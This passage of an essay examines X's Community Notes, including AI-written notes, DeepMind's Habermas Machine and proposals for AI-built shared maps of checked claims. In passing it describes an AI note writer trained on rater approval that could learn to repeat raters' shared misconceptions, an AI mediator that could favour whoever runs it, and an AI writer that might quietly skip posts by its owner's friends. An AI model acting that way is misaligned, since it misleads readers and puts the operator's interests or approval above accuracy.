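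The threshold of 0.40 still applied in November 2026, but X has added other conditions. A note's viewpoint score must be within 0.5 of zero, and helpful ratings must outnumber unhelpful ones by a minimum margin. X refits the main model every hour, briefly delays showing a newly successful note, and locks its status two weeks after it was written. Since late 2025, a second model has been able to approve notes with fewer ratings after the main model has evaluated them.

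### Effective notes that arrive late

Twitter showed the notes to a randomly chosen group of users, who were 25 to 34 per cent less likely than other users to like or repost the posts the notes were attached to. In an April 2022 survey of 15,935 users, people who saw a note that the formula had scored highly were about 26 per cent less likely to agree with the misleading claim, and the effect was about the same for Democrats and Republicans.

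In an observational study, Isaac Slaughter and colleagues compared each post that received a note with a weighted blend of similar posts that had not, and estimated that reposts fell by 46 per cent once the note appeared. Over the whole life of the post, the reduction was only about 12 per cent, because most of the reposting had already happened. On average a note appears 26 hours after the post, according to Laprevotte, and by then roughly 80 per cent of the likes, replies and reposts have usually taken place. The volunteers' deliberations take less time. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that notes that got a verdict did so a median of about six hours after they were written.

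X shows only about 9 per cent of proposed notes, and Laprevotte cites a finding that 91 per cent of posts with at least one proposed note never display any. Many of the notes that X doesn't show are probably good. Laprevotte reran X's main model and found about 530,000 notes that had met every other condition but fell short of the threshold. A third of them would have passed if they had kept receiving ratings like those they already had. But among the older notes in that third, 44 per cent received no ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

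Laprevotte proposes comparing each waiting note with notes X has already shown, and publishing it if the evidence behind it is at least as strong on every measure. In a replay of ten months of past ratings, this would have added about 36,000 notes. A sample of Community Notes raters had judged these about as good as the notes that only X's rule approved. Notes that both rules approve would have appeared about an hour sooner. The replay can't show how raters would behave if they knew about the new rule.

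The number of volunteers was also shrinking before AI started contributing. Indicator (2025) counted 26 per cent fewer notes in the first ten months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024, and 8.4 per cent fewer people writing at least one a month, though the number writing in Japanese grew. It also found that only 29 per cent of people who started writing notes in the first half of 2023 were still doing so two years later. In 2024 the most active 1 per cent of authors wrote almost a third of the notes that X showed. Wikipedia also depends on a small core of editors, but it has more than ten times as many active contributors as Community Notes.

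### Notes written by AI

In September 2025 X began letting AI programs propose notes. Anyone may build one, and *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the conditions. A new program first submits 50 practice notes, and at least 95 per cent of their links must work. Software also checks the notes for abuse and opinion. After that, the number of notes the program may propose each day depends on how people have rated its earlier ones. X labels the notes as AI-written, and they face the same human raters and threshold as any other note.

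AI-written Community Notes do well. R Street, an American think tank, examined nearly 424,000 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, including 31,464 written by 24 AI accounts. X showed 18.0 per cent of the AI notes and 8.9 per cent of the human ones. Among notes rated either helpful or unhelpful, 88.8 per cent of the AI notes were rated helpful, against 68.5 per cent of the human ones. Raters praised the AI notes' sourcing and neutral tone, and most often complained that a note was unnecessary. Part of the gap arises because X gives AI writers posts that users have already flagged, while volunteers may write about any post.

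*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) compared AI and human notes on the same posts. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li and Bakker's program published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes using 108,169 ratings. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all preferred the AI notes on average, though the advantage was smallest on the right. But X showed only 13.07 per cent of the AI notes, against 18.02 per cent of the human notes. The program had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so two-thirds of the time the human note came first and collected more ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

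Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 per cent of the notes visible in the first three weeks of May 2026, and described the people behind them as hobbyists and researchers. In October, DiResta (2026) reported in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself ran the six leading AI accounts. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, describe this system in detail. In June 2026 it produced 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of the notes X showed.

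X's AI note writer first predicts which posts are likely to end up with a successful note. Two versions of Grok then research each chosen post and draft up to three notes each, or decline if they find no good source. Other models reject drafts that raters would probably dislike, and one compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages. Once raters can see a note, another model monitors the ratings and may delete the note after as few as three. Early deletion saves volunteers' time, and X's notes received only 22 per cent of all ratings. Human writers still matter, since 30 per cent of the posts with a visible note had no AI proposal.

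The number of notes X shows each day rose by 86 per cent between September 2025 and September 2026. R Street found that the number of human notes held roughly steady over the seven months it studied, so AI does not seem to have driven volunteers out so far. The risk comes from how the AI note writers are trained. SpaceXAI trained one of its two on what people had previously found helpful, which teaches it to write notes that pass. On most posts, notes pass because they are accurate and well sourced, but where raters share a misconception, this training would teach the model to repeat it.

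AI note writers also depend on people to establish the facts. DiResta built one to correct rumours about the November 2026 elections and found that state and local election websites often blocked it, so it could not use their information until a reporter or fact-checker published it elsewhere.

Since February 2026, people and AI have also worked on the same notes. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) describes Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note at a contributor's request. Other contributors rate the draft and suggest changes, and the system replaces the draft when it rates a new version as a real improvement. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) adds that at least five people must rate a draft before X scores it.

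### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind had already tried this cycle of drafting, criticism and revision on political questions. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues published the results in *Science* in October 2024. They named their system the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who holds that political decisions gain legitimacy from free and reasoned discussion. The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of about five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A session went as follows:

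1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion on the question.
2. A language model read all the opinions and drafted many candidate statements for the whole group.
3. A second model predicted how strongly each person would endorse each candidate. A program combined the predictions into a ranking, much as in an election with ranked ballots, and sent the winner to the group.
4. Each person rated the statement and wrote a criticism of it.
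5. The first model drafted new versions that took account of the criticisms, the second ranked them, and the group judged the result.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56 per cent of the time, and rated them higher for clarity, informativeness and fairness. The human mediators were other participants, so this does not show that the system would beat an experienced professional. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that people approved of the revised statements more than the first ones, even allowing for the extra time they had spent on them. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minorities somewhat more weight.

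The discussions also changed people's views. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average, the equivalent of four people in a hundred changing sides on an evenly divided question. It is hard to say how much of this modest shift came from good arguments and how much from seeing a well-written statement that the group had approved. A model that can write a persuasive compromise could also write one that favours the preferences of whoever runs it.

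The first model was a version of Chinchilla, which DeepMind built in 2022, and any current assistant would write better. Better drafting does not get people to take part, however. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion moves on, however many opinions the AI can combine. It tries letting each person send an AI representative to deliberate instead. This saves time, but the people represented may miss what changed minds in 2023, which was reading and answering a statement that included their opponents' concerns.

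Public bodies have mostly used a simpler tool, Polis. Participants write short statements and vote on one another's, and the software sorts the participants into opinion groups and highlights the statements that every group supports. Taiwan used it in 2015 to consult the public on rules for Uber. In early 2025 Bowling Green, a city in Kentucky, used it to plan for the next 25 years, and AI tools from the Google unit Jigsaw sorted and summarised the results. Nearly 8,000 residents cast more than a million votes on about 4,000 ideas, and more than 80 per cent of voters agreed on over half of the ideas. Residents wrote the ideas themselves, unlike the statements the Habermas Machine produces, and the officials who received the results had no obligation to act on them.

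It is doubtful whether people would trust a more active AI mediator. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people, especially those already sceptical of AI, were less willing to join a discussion if AI ran it. An AI-run consultation could therefore leave out the sceptics, whose agreement it most needs.

Some critics reject agreement as the aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted discussion to aim for consensus. On this reading, people need enough common ground to argue at all, and a system that searches for the statement most of them will accept may cut the argument short. An acceptable compromise is useful to a group that has to decide on a bus route, but a group debating assisted suicide may learn more from a clear account of where its members differ, which Polis provides, than from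 a single agreed statement.

### When agreement and truth come apart

In the summer of 2026 a right-wing influencer posted screenshots of the Associated Press's results page as it updated the ballot count for mayor of Los Angeles, and claimed the changing numbers were evidence of fraud. Musk and others spread the claim. The governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed it, and volunteers and AI programs both submitted notes. According to DiResta, none of the notes cleared the rating process.

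NewsGuard also found that 93.1 per cent of the false claims it examined about the November elections carried no note, including several that Musk had shared, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). A bridging rule is weakest on the questions that divide people most, because raters on one side have a reason to reject a true correction. Wells expected people to agree once they shared the facts, but here they had the facts in front of them and still did not agree.

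A missing note can also mislead readers. Experiments by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false headlines carry a warning, readers rate the ones without a warning as more accurate than they otherwise would. Readers on X may similarly take the absence of a note as a sign that a post is accurate.

Part of the trouble is that the formula allows for only one kind of disagreement. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the basic model on 212.9 million ratings and gave each person two viewpoint scores instead of one. The first matched left and right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X had shown 71.5 per cent of those that also caused little division on the second score, but only 11.7 per cent of those that caused the most.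 A note about vaccines that cites a health agency could win over trusting people in both parties and still not be shown. Some of these notes may simply be worse, as Andreou and Sirivianos acknowledge, but X's single score cannot record that their support crossed party lines.

A second score would not settle what X should do with such notes. If X also required agreement between trusting and distrustful people, it would probably show even fewer notes about vaccines. If X ignored that division, distrustful people would have good reason to think their views no longer counted.

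Defenders of the scheme can answer that it mostly fails by withholding notes rather than by publishing false ones. An agreement rule could in principle promote a falsehood that both sides like, but a study of notes on COVID vaccines found 97 per cent of them entirely accurate. Other research has found that small, politically balanced crowds judge news about as well as professional fact-checkers. Readers also seem to trust the notes. In Twitter's survey of December 2021, Democrats rated the notes that the formula chose about three percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by simpler rules, and Republicans rated them about ten points more helpful. About 70 per cent of Republicans thought that professional fact-checkers favoured one side, so a method that doesn't rely on fact-checkers' authority has an advantage with them.

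The trade-off resembles Wikipedia's preference for verifiability over truth. Wikipedia's editors follow reliable sources and the formula uses agreement because strangers can check both. Both rules work well when the sources or the agreement match the truth. Wikipedia can at least describe both sides of a dispute, whereas X either shows a note or shows nothing. If readers came to rely on such notes across the whole web, as some people now propose, there would still be gaps on the most disputed subjects.

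### Organised raters and a single owner

A system that publishes whatever opponents agree on gives people a reason to fake agreement or withhold it. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated minority of 5 to 20 per cent of raters could block chosen notes, and other work in which accounts faked agreement between the two sides. *Gaming Consensus* (2026), a study of such manipulation, lists some of X's defences, including software that looks for groups of accounts with suspiciously similar ratings and a waiting period in which more people can rate a newly successful note. The nine extra ratings in the formula also help, because they stop a handful of accounts from pushing a note over the threshold alone. But the extra ratings also hold back good notes that few people have rated, so X cannot easily make the system both safer and faster.

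The original formula also guarded against bad raters by ignoring anyone whose early ratings matched the eventual verdict less than 66 per cent of the time, which removed roughly half of the raters and ratings. This kept out careless people and vandals, but it may also have removed those who were right when most others were wrong, and it gave everyone else a reason to guess what the majority would decide.

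As owner, Musk has more power over Community Notes than any group of raters. In February 2025, after notes contradicted claims about the popularity of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, Musk wrote that governments and established media were gaming the system and that he was working to fix it. He could change the threshold, the rules for raters or the AI writers' allowances at any time. The company that sets the rules now also writes more than half of the notes people see, using a model that has sometimes echoed Musk's opinions.

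The best reply to this worry is that X publishes both the code and the ratings. Buterin (2023), in *What do I think about Community Notes?*, an essay by a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, points out that anyone can download the data, run the program and check the result against what X shows. Andreou and Sirivianos did roughly this. In an earlier one-score version of their refit, notes X had approved scored higher than notes it had rejected in about 99 per cent of possible pairs. X has also released the code of its AI writer, and Miller and colleagues report that it gets no privileged access and faces the same quotas as outside programs. Grokipedia offered no such check, so outsiders needed the Tow Center's saved copy to show that its log had changed.

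An owner can still change a rule when the code is public, but the change is hard to hide. Public code would not reveal a subtler bias, such as an AI writer that skipped posts by the owner's friends, unless somebody compared the posts it skipped with the ones it corrected. The protection also lasts only as long as X keeps releasing the data. Meta began using X's algorithm in 2025 and TikTok runs a similar scheme, but according to a submission in *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), neither publishes comparable data about its contributors. Meta reports that it shows about 6 per cent of proposed notes, and outsiders cannot read the rest.

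## Proposals to build a shared layer of checked claims with AI

Community Notes corrects posts on one social network, whose owner controls the rules. Several groups want something similar for everything people read, with the evidence behind each claim open to anyone. Forethought, an Oxford research group that studies how the world might cope with advanced AI, describes five tools for this in *Design Sketches* (2025). Oliver Sourbut and Ben Goldhaber wrote another plan, *A Full Epistemic Stack*, in a personal capacity while working at the Future of Life Foundation, a non-profit that supports such projects. Both plans assume that language models can now do clerical work that was too expensive for any earlier scheme. Both also treat building the software as easier than getting people to use it.

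### Five tools

The first of Forethought's tools would extend Community Notes to the whole web. A reader's browser would show a small card beside a doubtful claim on any site, with a correction and a link to a longer report. AI models would write the cards and predict which ones a broad range of readers would find helpful, so a card could appear before many people had rated it. That would remove most of the delay that weakens notes on X. Until the ratings came in, though, the card would depend on a model's prediction that readers would agree it was helpful.

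The second tool would flag milder faults, such as loaded language, selective quotation, or a citation that does not support the sentence it is attached to. Writers could run it on their own drafts, like a spellchecker.

The third would keep track records for public figures. It would collect their past statements, sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises, and score each kind. Many statements are too vague to score directly, so Forethought suggests averaging over the plausible readings. Suppose a minister says that a tax cut will soon pay for itself, and it does so after six years. The prediction fails if "soon" means two years and succeeds if it means ten. Giving the two readings equal weight would earn the minister half credit. People could protect their scores by saying only dull things or by deleting old mistakes, so the tool would record those habits too.

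The fourth is a set of public tests of AI models' honesty. One kind changes only the company or party named in a question and checks whether the model's answer changes. Another tests calibration, meaning whether claims that a model rates 70 per cent likely are true about seven times in ten. An examiner can set the penalty for each answer as the square of the gap between the model's stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the evidence supports a 70 per cent chance, a model that honestly answers 70 per cent has an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A model that overstates its confidence and answers 90 per cent does worse, with an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. Forethought also wants a "pedantic mode" in which a model avoids any sentence that a careful reader could take to be false.

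Provenance tracing, the fifth tool, would link each claim to its sources, and those sources to their own, back to the original data. The other four tools could work separately or as parts of provenance tracing.

### One claim, from source to judgement

Sourbut and Goldhaber's "stack" is a set of layers, each of which uses the one below. The bottom layer gathers sources, the middle one records how claims and evidence relate, and the top one helps people decide what to believe. Wikipedia's old sentence about the Haymarket trial, which Timothy Messer-Kruse tried to correct, makes a good test, though it is not their example. With Forethought's steps for provenance tracing added, it would go through the layers as follows:

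1. **Gathering.** Software collects the Wikipedia article, the histories it cites, the court records and Messer-Kruse's book, and notes who wrote each one and when.
2. **Splitting.** A model breaks each text into single claims, as Otlet wanted to do on cards, and rewrites each so that it makes sense alone. "They had no evidence" becomes "The prosecution in the Haymarket trial offered no evidence connecting the defendants with the bomb".
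3. **Tracing support.** The software follows the citations backwards. If three histories all turn out to rely on a fourth, a reader sees one source instead of four.
4. **Mapping the dispute.** The testimony of the 118 witnesses goes beside the claim as an objection, together with any reply that historians have made to it.
5. **Judging.** A reader who trusts the majority of historians and a reader who prefers court records can now reach different conclusions from the same map.

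Messer-Kruse would have gained a lot from this, since the map could have shown his objection on the day he made it.

The fourth step is hard because a historian who wrote that there was "no evidence" may have meant no evidence worth believing. If the model takes the phrase literally, the testimony refutes the claim, but if it allows for the second meaning, the two sides differ only about how far to trust the witnesses. Henri Stein made this point against Otlet when he said that a bibliographer must read, understand and criticise. The model therefore makes judgements while it builds the map, before the reader makes any.

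Errors also build up along a chain. If a model describes each link correctly 95 times in 100 and the errors are independent, a chain of five links is entirely correct only 77 per cent of the time. Forethought acknowledges this problem. Sourbut and Goldhaber propose having other models and people check the links, sometimes by trying to refute them. These checks work better when done by people, or by models that make different mistakes, than by several models trained on much the same text.

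### What a checked post costs

Forethought estimates that an AI model would need to generate about 1,000 tokens to deal with one post. This covers deciding whether the post needs a note, working out what to say, and writing it. The group thinks 100 tokens is probably too few and 10,000 too many. It puts the cost at 1 to 10 cents a post, which implies a price of $10 to $100 per million tokens:

cost per post = tokens generated × price per token

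Whether that is expensive depends on how many people read the note, because the model writes it only once.

| Readers of the post | Cost per thousand readers at 1 cent a post | Cost per thousand readers at 10 cents a post |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $100 |
| 10 | $1 | $10 |
| 1,000 | 1 cent | 10 cents |
| 100,000 | 0.01 cent | 0.1 cent |

Advertisers pay social networks a few dollars per thousand views, so a note on a post with ten readers could cost as much as the network earns from showing the post. If the post has a thousand readers, the note costs little compared with the ad revenue.

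When the sketches appeared, the main models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI cost between $10 and $25 per million tokens generated, near the bottom of the implied range. Prices change with almost every release, but the conclusion does not depend much on them. Even at a dollar a post, ten times Forethought's upper figure, a note with 10,000 readers would cost a hundredth of a cent per reader.

The estimate leaves out the cost of reading. Opening five web pages of 5,000 tokens each adds 25,000 input tokens, which cost roughly 3 to 12 cents at late 2025 prices, more than the writing. This matters little for a popular post but a good deal for an obscure one.

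A platform would also have to predict which posts will spread in order to decide which to check, and it would sometimes be wrong. Checking all 500 million posts a day, a figure often given for X, would cost $5 million a day at one cent each. Waiting until a post is popular would save nearly all of that money, but by then much of the audience would have seen the post without a note.

Flagging rhetoric costs far more. In Forethought's example, a person reads 30 pages an hour, each with 20 sentences, and the software calls a model five times per sentence at 1,000 tokens a call. An hour's reading therefore takes 3 million tokens (30 × 20 × 5 × 1,000), which would cost $30 to $300 at the prices used for posts, though a very cheap model might do it for a dollar. Few people would pay this to have their own reading checked, but a newspaper could mark up an article once for all its readers.

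All these savings depend on readers sharing the same result, so they are lost when a model tailors a note or flag to one person's views.

### Choices made with earlier failures in mind

Sourbut and Goldhaber made several design choices that would avoid troubles seen in earlier schemes.

The proposals would divide storage and processing among many organisations. Each could keep copies and look after the subjects it knows, as public libraries do with their collections, so the layer would survive the loss of any one of them. By contrast, Otlet's only complete catalogue stayed in a building that the government could take back, and Grokipedia stopped changing for five months because one company's system stopped.

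They also avoid giving each claim a fixed probability, which they think is too rigid for the varied ways in which people reason. Lenat's team abandoned numerical certainties in Cyc because its members were making up the numbers. Sourbut and Jacobson (2026), in *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs*, mention six analysts who worked independently on the origin of COVID-19, using the same evidence and the same method of multiplying together the weight of each piece of evidence. The highest of their results was about 10²³ times the lowest. Modest disagreements can produce such a gap. Two analysts who differ by a factor of three on every item, always in the same direction, will be that far apart after 48 items.

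In their design, the last step is for each user to decide which sources to trust. Applications would use the same map of claims but could weigh sources differently, so nobody would need Wells's board of editors to approve a single answer. People could add objections but not erase earlier entries, and attempts to discredit a claim would also be recorded.

Language models can read untidy text and convert between formats, so Sourbut and Goldhaber expect precise formats to matter less than they did for the Semantic Web. They like "nanopublications", single findings that scientists publish with their provenance in a computer-readable form, but their plan does not require everyone to adopt them.

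These choices move authority to the people who design applications, where it is less visible. Sourbut and Goldhaber expect AI assistants, news sites and other applications to consult the layers on people's behalf, with few people consulting them directly. Whoever designs an application will then choose which sources it trusts. Users could change the settings, but most people leave settings alone. AI companies would therefore keep the authority they already have over their assistants' answers, although critics could check those answers against the public map.

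Sourbut and Goldhaber themselves raise a related objection, that a cult could build its own version of the stack. They answer that cults already do this in primitive ways, that the attempt would be inconvenient, and that the shared evidence would still help everyone else. This answer is fair but limited. A government has more money than a cult, and Ruwiki shows how easily a government's supporters can edit a copy of a free encyclopedia.

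### A virus, a black hole and eggs

On 4 June 2026 the Future of Life Foundation announced a competition to test how well current AI could build such maps. It set aside about $200,000 for prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 and took entries until 19 July. The organisers complained that existing research tools and AI-written personal wikis mostly serve one person's needs, and asked for methods whose results other people could check, combine and extend.

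Entrants had three test cases, and the judges would also try their methods on others:

- **Where COVID-19 came from.** In a debate in early 2024, with $100,000 at stake, Saar Wilf of the analysis company Rootclaim argued that the virus had leaked from a laboratory. Peter Miller argued that it had passed from animals to people. After 15 hours of argument, two expert judges ruled decisively for Miller.
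- **Whether the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, could create a black hole that destroys the Earth.** Physicists regard this as settled, so the task is to show what their confidence depends on.
- **Whether eggs are good for you.** Here much of the work lies in deciding what the question means, since the answer may differ from one person to another.

The collider case shows why a map of dependencies could help. The usual argument that the collider is safe is that cosmic rays have struck the Earth for billions of years with more energy than the collider can produce. But anything a cosmic ray created would probably fly straight through the planet, while something made in a collider might move slowly enough to stay. Physicists therefore also argue from white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop such objects and have survived. A reader who saw only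 the first argument could find the gap in it and conclude that the physicists had overlooked it.

*$5,000 and other good things I got from FLF's Epistack contest* (Lewis, 2026) reports on the entry by Bruce Lewis, who runs HowTruthful, a website that shows a statement with a five-point rating and, below it, the arguments for and against. Each argument has its own page, with its own rating and arguments. Lewis had refused to allow AI on the site so that people would make the judgements, but the contest separated structure from assessment, which suggested a compromise. He wrote instructions that let an AI agent split documents and YouTube videos into linked statements, each with a pointer to its source, and left all the ratings to people.

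The judges gave Lewis's entry $5,000 and the label "Promising". Some found the site charming and others did not, and they wanted "a bit more meat on the backend" so that many people could use it together. The entry worked only with the part of the site that keeps each user's data on their own device. Lewis has since made it easier for people to publish a whole tree of arguments and to reuse each other's. About 200 people joined the contest's online forum, and some are still improving their projects.

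Lewis's entry still required human labour. An early version of the instructions produced a faulty map of the evidence on eggs, and Lewis repaired one branch by hand. The COVID map took a lot of work with an AI assistant.

Another prototype scores academic papers for signs of fraud. When a user gave it a paper dated December 2024, it returned a 90 per cent retraction score because it treated the date as being in the future, though it found little else wrong. A person would have dismissed that objection immediately. If the tool's scores had fed into a shared layer, the error could have damaged the standing of every claim that relied on the paper.

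### Why this time might be different

Sourbut and Jacobson think that good investigations are rare mainly because they take diligence, an open mind and a great deal of time, and only occasionally because they need brilliance. The argument for using AI is that language models can supply much of the diligence by reading sources, following citations and comparing what different people have said. If investigators publish the results in a form that others can reuse, each investigation can build on earlier ones. Sourbut and Goldhaber add that nobody built a shared layer like this before because the technology has only just arrived.

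The claim about reading is right. A Cyc rule took 80 minutes, which would cost $40 at $30 an hour, and a model can draft a comparable statement for a few cents. A few computers could now clear in days the backlog that Otlet's small offices never cleared.

However, having a person check a claim costs much more than having AI draft it. One minute of checking at the same wage costs 50 cents, at least five times what Forethought allows for the machine's work on a post. People could check only a sample, or only the claims that others rely on most, but the savings would then depend on how much everyone is willing to trust the unchecked claims.

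The COVID debate also counts against the diagnosis. Both sides had put in enormous effort and had access to the same evidence. That was enough for two judges with no stake in the result to reach the same verdict, but Wilf's company still thought it had lost partly because the format favoured the debater who had memorised more. A better map might have removed that complaint, but it might also have given each side more to argue about. More labour helps people who want to find the answer much more than it helps people who are defending one.

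### People who would not bother

Forethought sees a conflict at the centre of its plans, since the tools are most valuable if they reach many people but most people will not seek them out. Sourbut likewise does not expect everyone to adopt such tools, and guesses that a thousand are ignored for every one that becomes popular. He takes some encouragement from Wikipedia, Stack Overflow and, with reservations, Reddit and ChatGPT.

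Those successes all gave people something they wanted on the first visit, such as an article, an answer or a conversation. Provenance tracing offers much less to its first users, because a map with few claims seldom covers the one they are reading about. Forethought notes that if a system is useful only when it is large and complete, its builders also get little feedback along the way about which choices were good.

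Both proposals would start with people who already have a pressing need. Journalists could use a button that checks whether a paper supports the sentence citing it, and peer reviewers could use it on the manuscripts they receive. Financial firms might pay for the track records of companies whose statements they trade on. Other software could carry the results to everyone else, much as weather forecasts reach people who have never looked at satellite data. This seems the most realistic route, because nobody has to change their habits. Cycorp also relied on paying customers, who kept Cyc going but did nothing to make it public.

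The plans could work with fewer readers than these worries suggest. Forethought compares lying to corruption, which tends to be either rare and risky or common and safe. Most people don't lie when they expect to be caught, and the few who do attract attention, but when everybody lies, no one faces consequences for it. Better tools could make lying rare in a society where it is now common if politicians and companies expected someone to check what they said, even if most voters never did.

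There is some evidence for this. Before the 2012 American elections, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler sent letters to randomly chosen state legislators, warning them that fact-checkers could damage their reputations. These legislators were less likely than others to receive a poor rating from fact-checkers or to have their accuracy publicly questioned. However, few legislators in either group faced such criticism, and the study covered a single campaign. Politicians whose supporters despise fact-checkers have little to fear from them, and probably from an AI version too.

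### Money, lawsuits and upkeep

The harshest criticism of Sourbut and Goldhaber's proposal came from a commenter who said that a great deal of money goes into influencing public opinion and that most recent projects to improve public reasoning have ended up enforcing a political agenda. The commenter's examples don't support "most", but the incentive to capture such a tool is real, and it grows as more people use the tool. Another reader suggested an open ledger in which people would back their positions with a visible stake, but wondered whether this would only hand control to whoever had the most resources. The first commenter doubted the idea because much of knowledge consists of explaining things and finding the right concepts, which a list of positions marked true or false leaves out.

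Dividing the store of claims among many parties makes an obvious takeover harder, but interested groups could still skew it less visibly by funding selected research. Sourbut and Goldhaber suggest that institutions with an interest in a question could pay for the AI work on it. An association of egg producers could then commission hundreds of careful investigations into the benefits of eggs and none into the risks. Every entry could be accurate and properly sourced while the collection as a whole misled people. Cheap AI labour makes this easier, because the side with more money can buy more of it.

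Sourbut hopes that tools for scrutiny will favour honest people. He takes the idea from the blogger Scott Alexander, who calls reasoned debate an "asymmetric weapon" because, done properly, it can only prove things that are true. A map of evidence has this property to some extent, since a false claim should gather more objections over time. But somebody has to look for the objections, and any summary the reader sees has to include them. Forethought expects unreliable people to attack the tools as biased and perhaps to build rival ones. It proposes publishing the tools' methods, which would help a journalist who compares two tools but not a reader who cannot tell an honest method from a fake one.

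Publishing the method is also Forethought's main suggestion for avoiding lawsuits over track records. A rating service would say that it only reports what its method produced. That may persuade some courts, but it would not comfort a person wrongly labelled a liar. If a service scored 300 statements by each of 10,000 public figures and got 1 per cent of them wrong, it would publish 30,000 false verdicts about named people. Defending even a few of them in court could ruin a small charity, though each verdict costs next to nothing to compute. In 2025 Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over a false statement in an AI Overview that the state's attorney general was suing the company.

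It is also unclear who would pay for upkeep. Sourbut and Goldhaber regard the layer as a public good that would need philanthropy or public money, along with whatever the platforms using it contribute. The competition's organisers hope for knowledge bases that keep growing, but prizes reward people for building them, not for correcting them five years later. A model can recheck old claims cheaply and would easily handle a changed price, a retracted paper or a new trial. Somebody still has to pay for the rechecking each month, decide what to do when the model's verdict changes, and notice if the rechecking stops.
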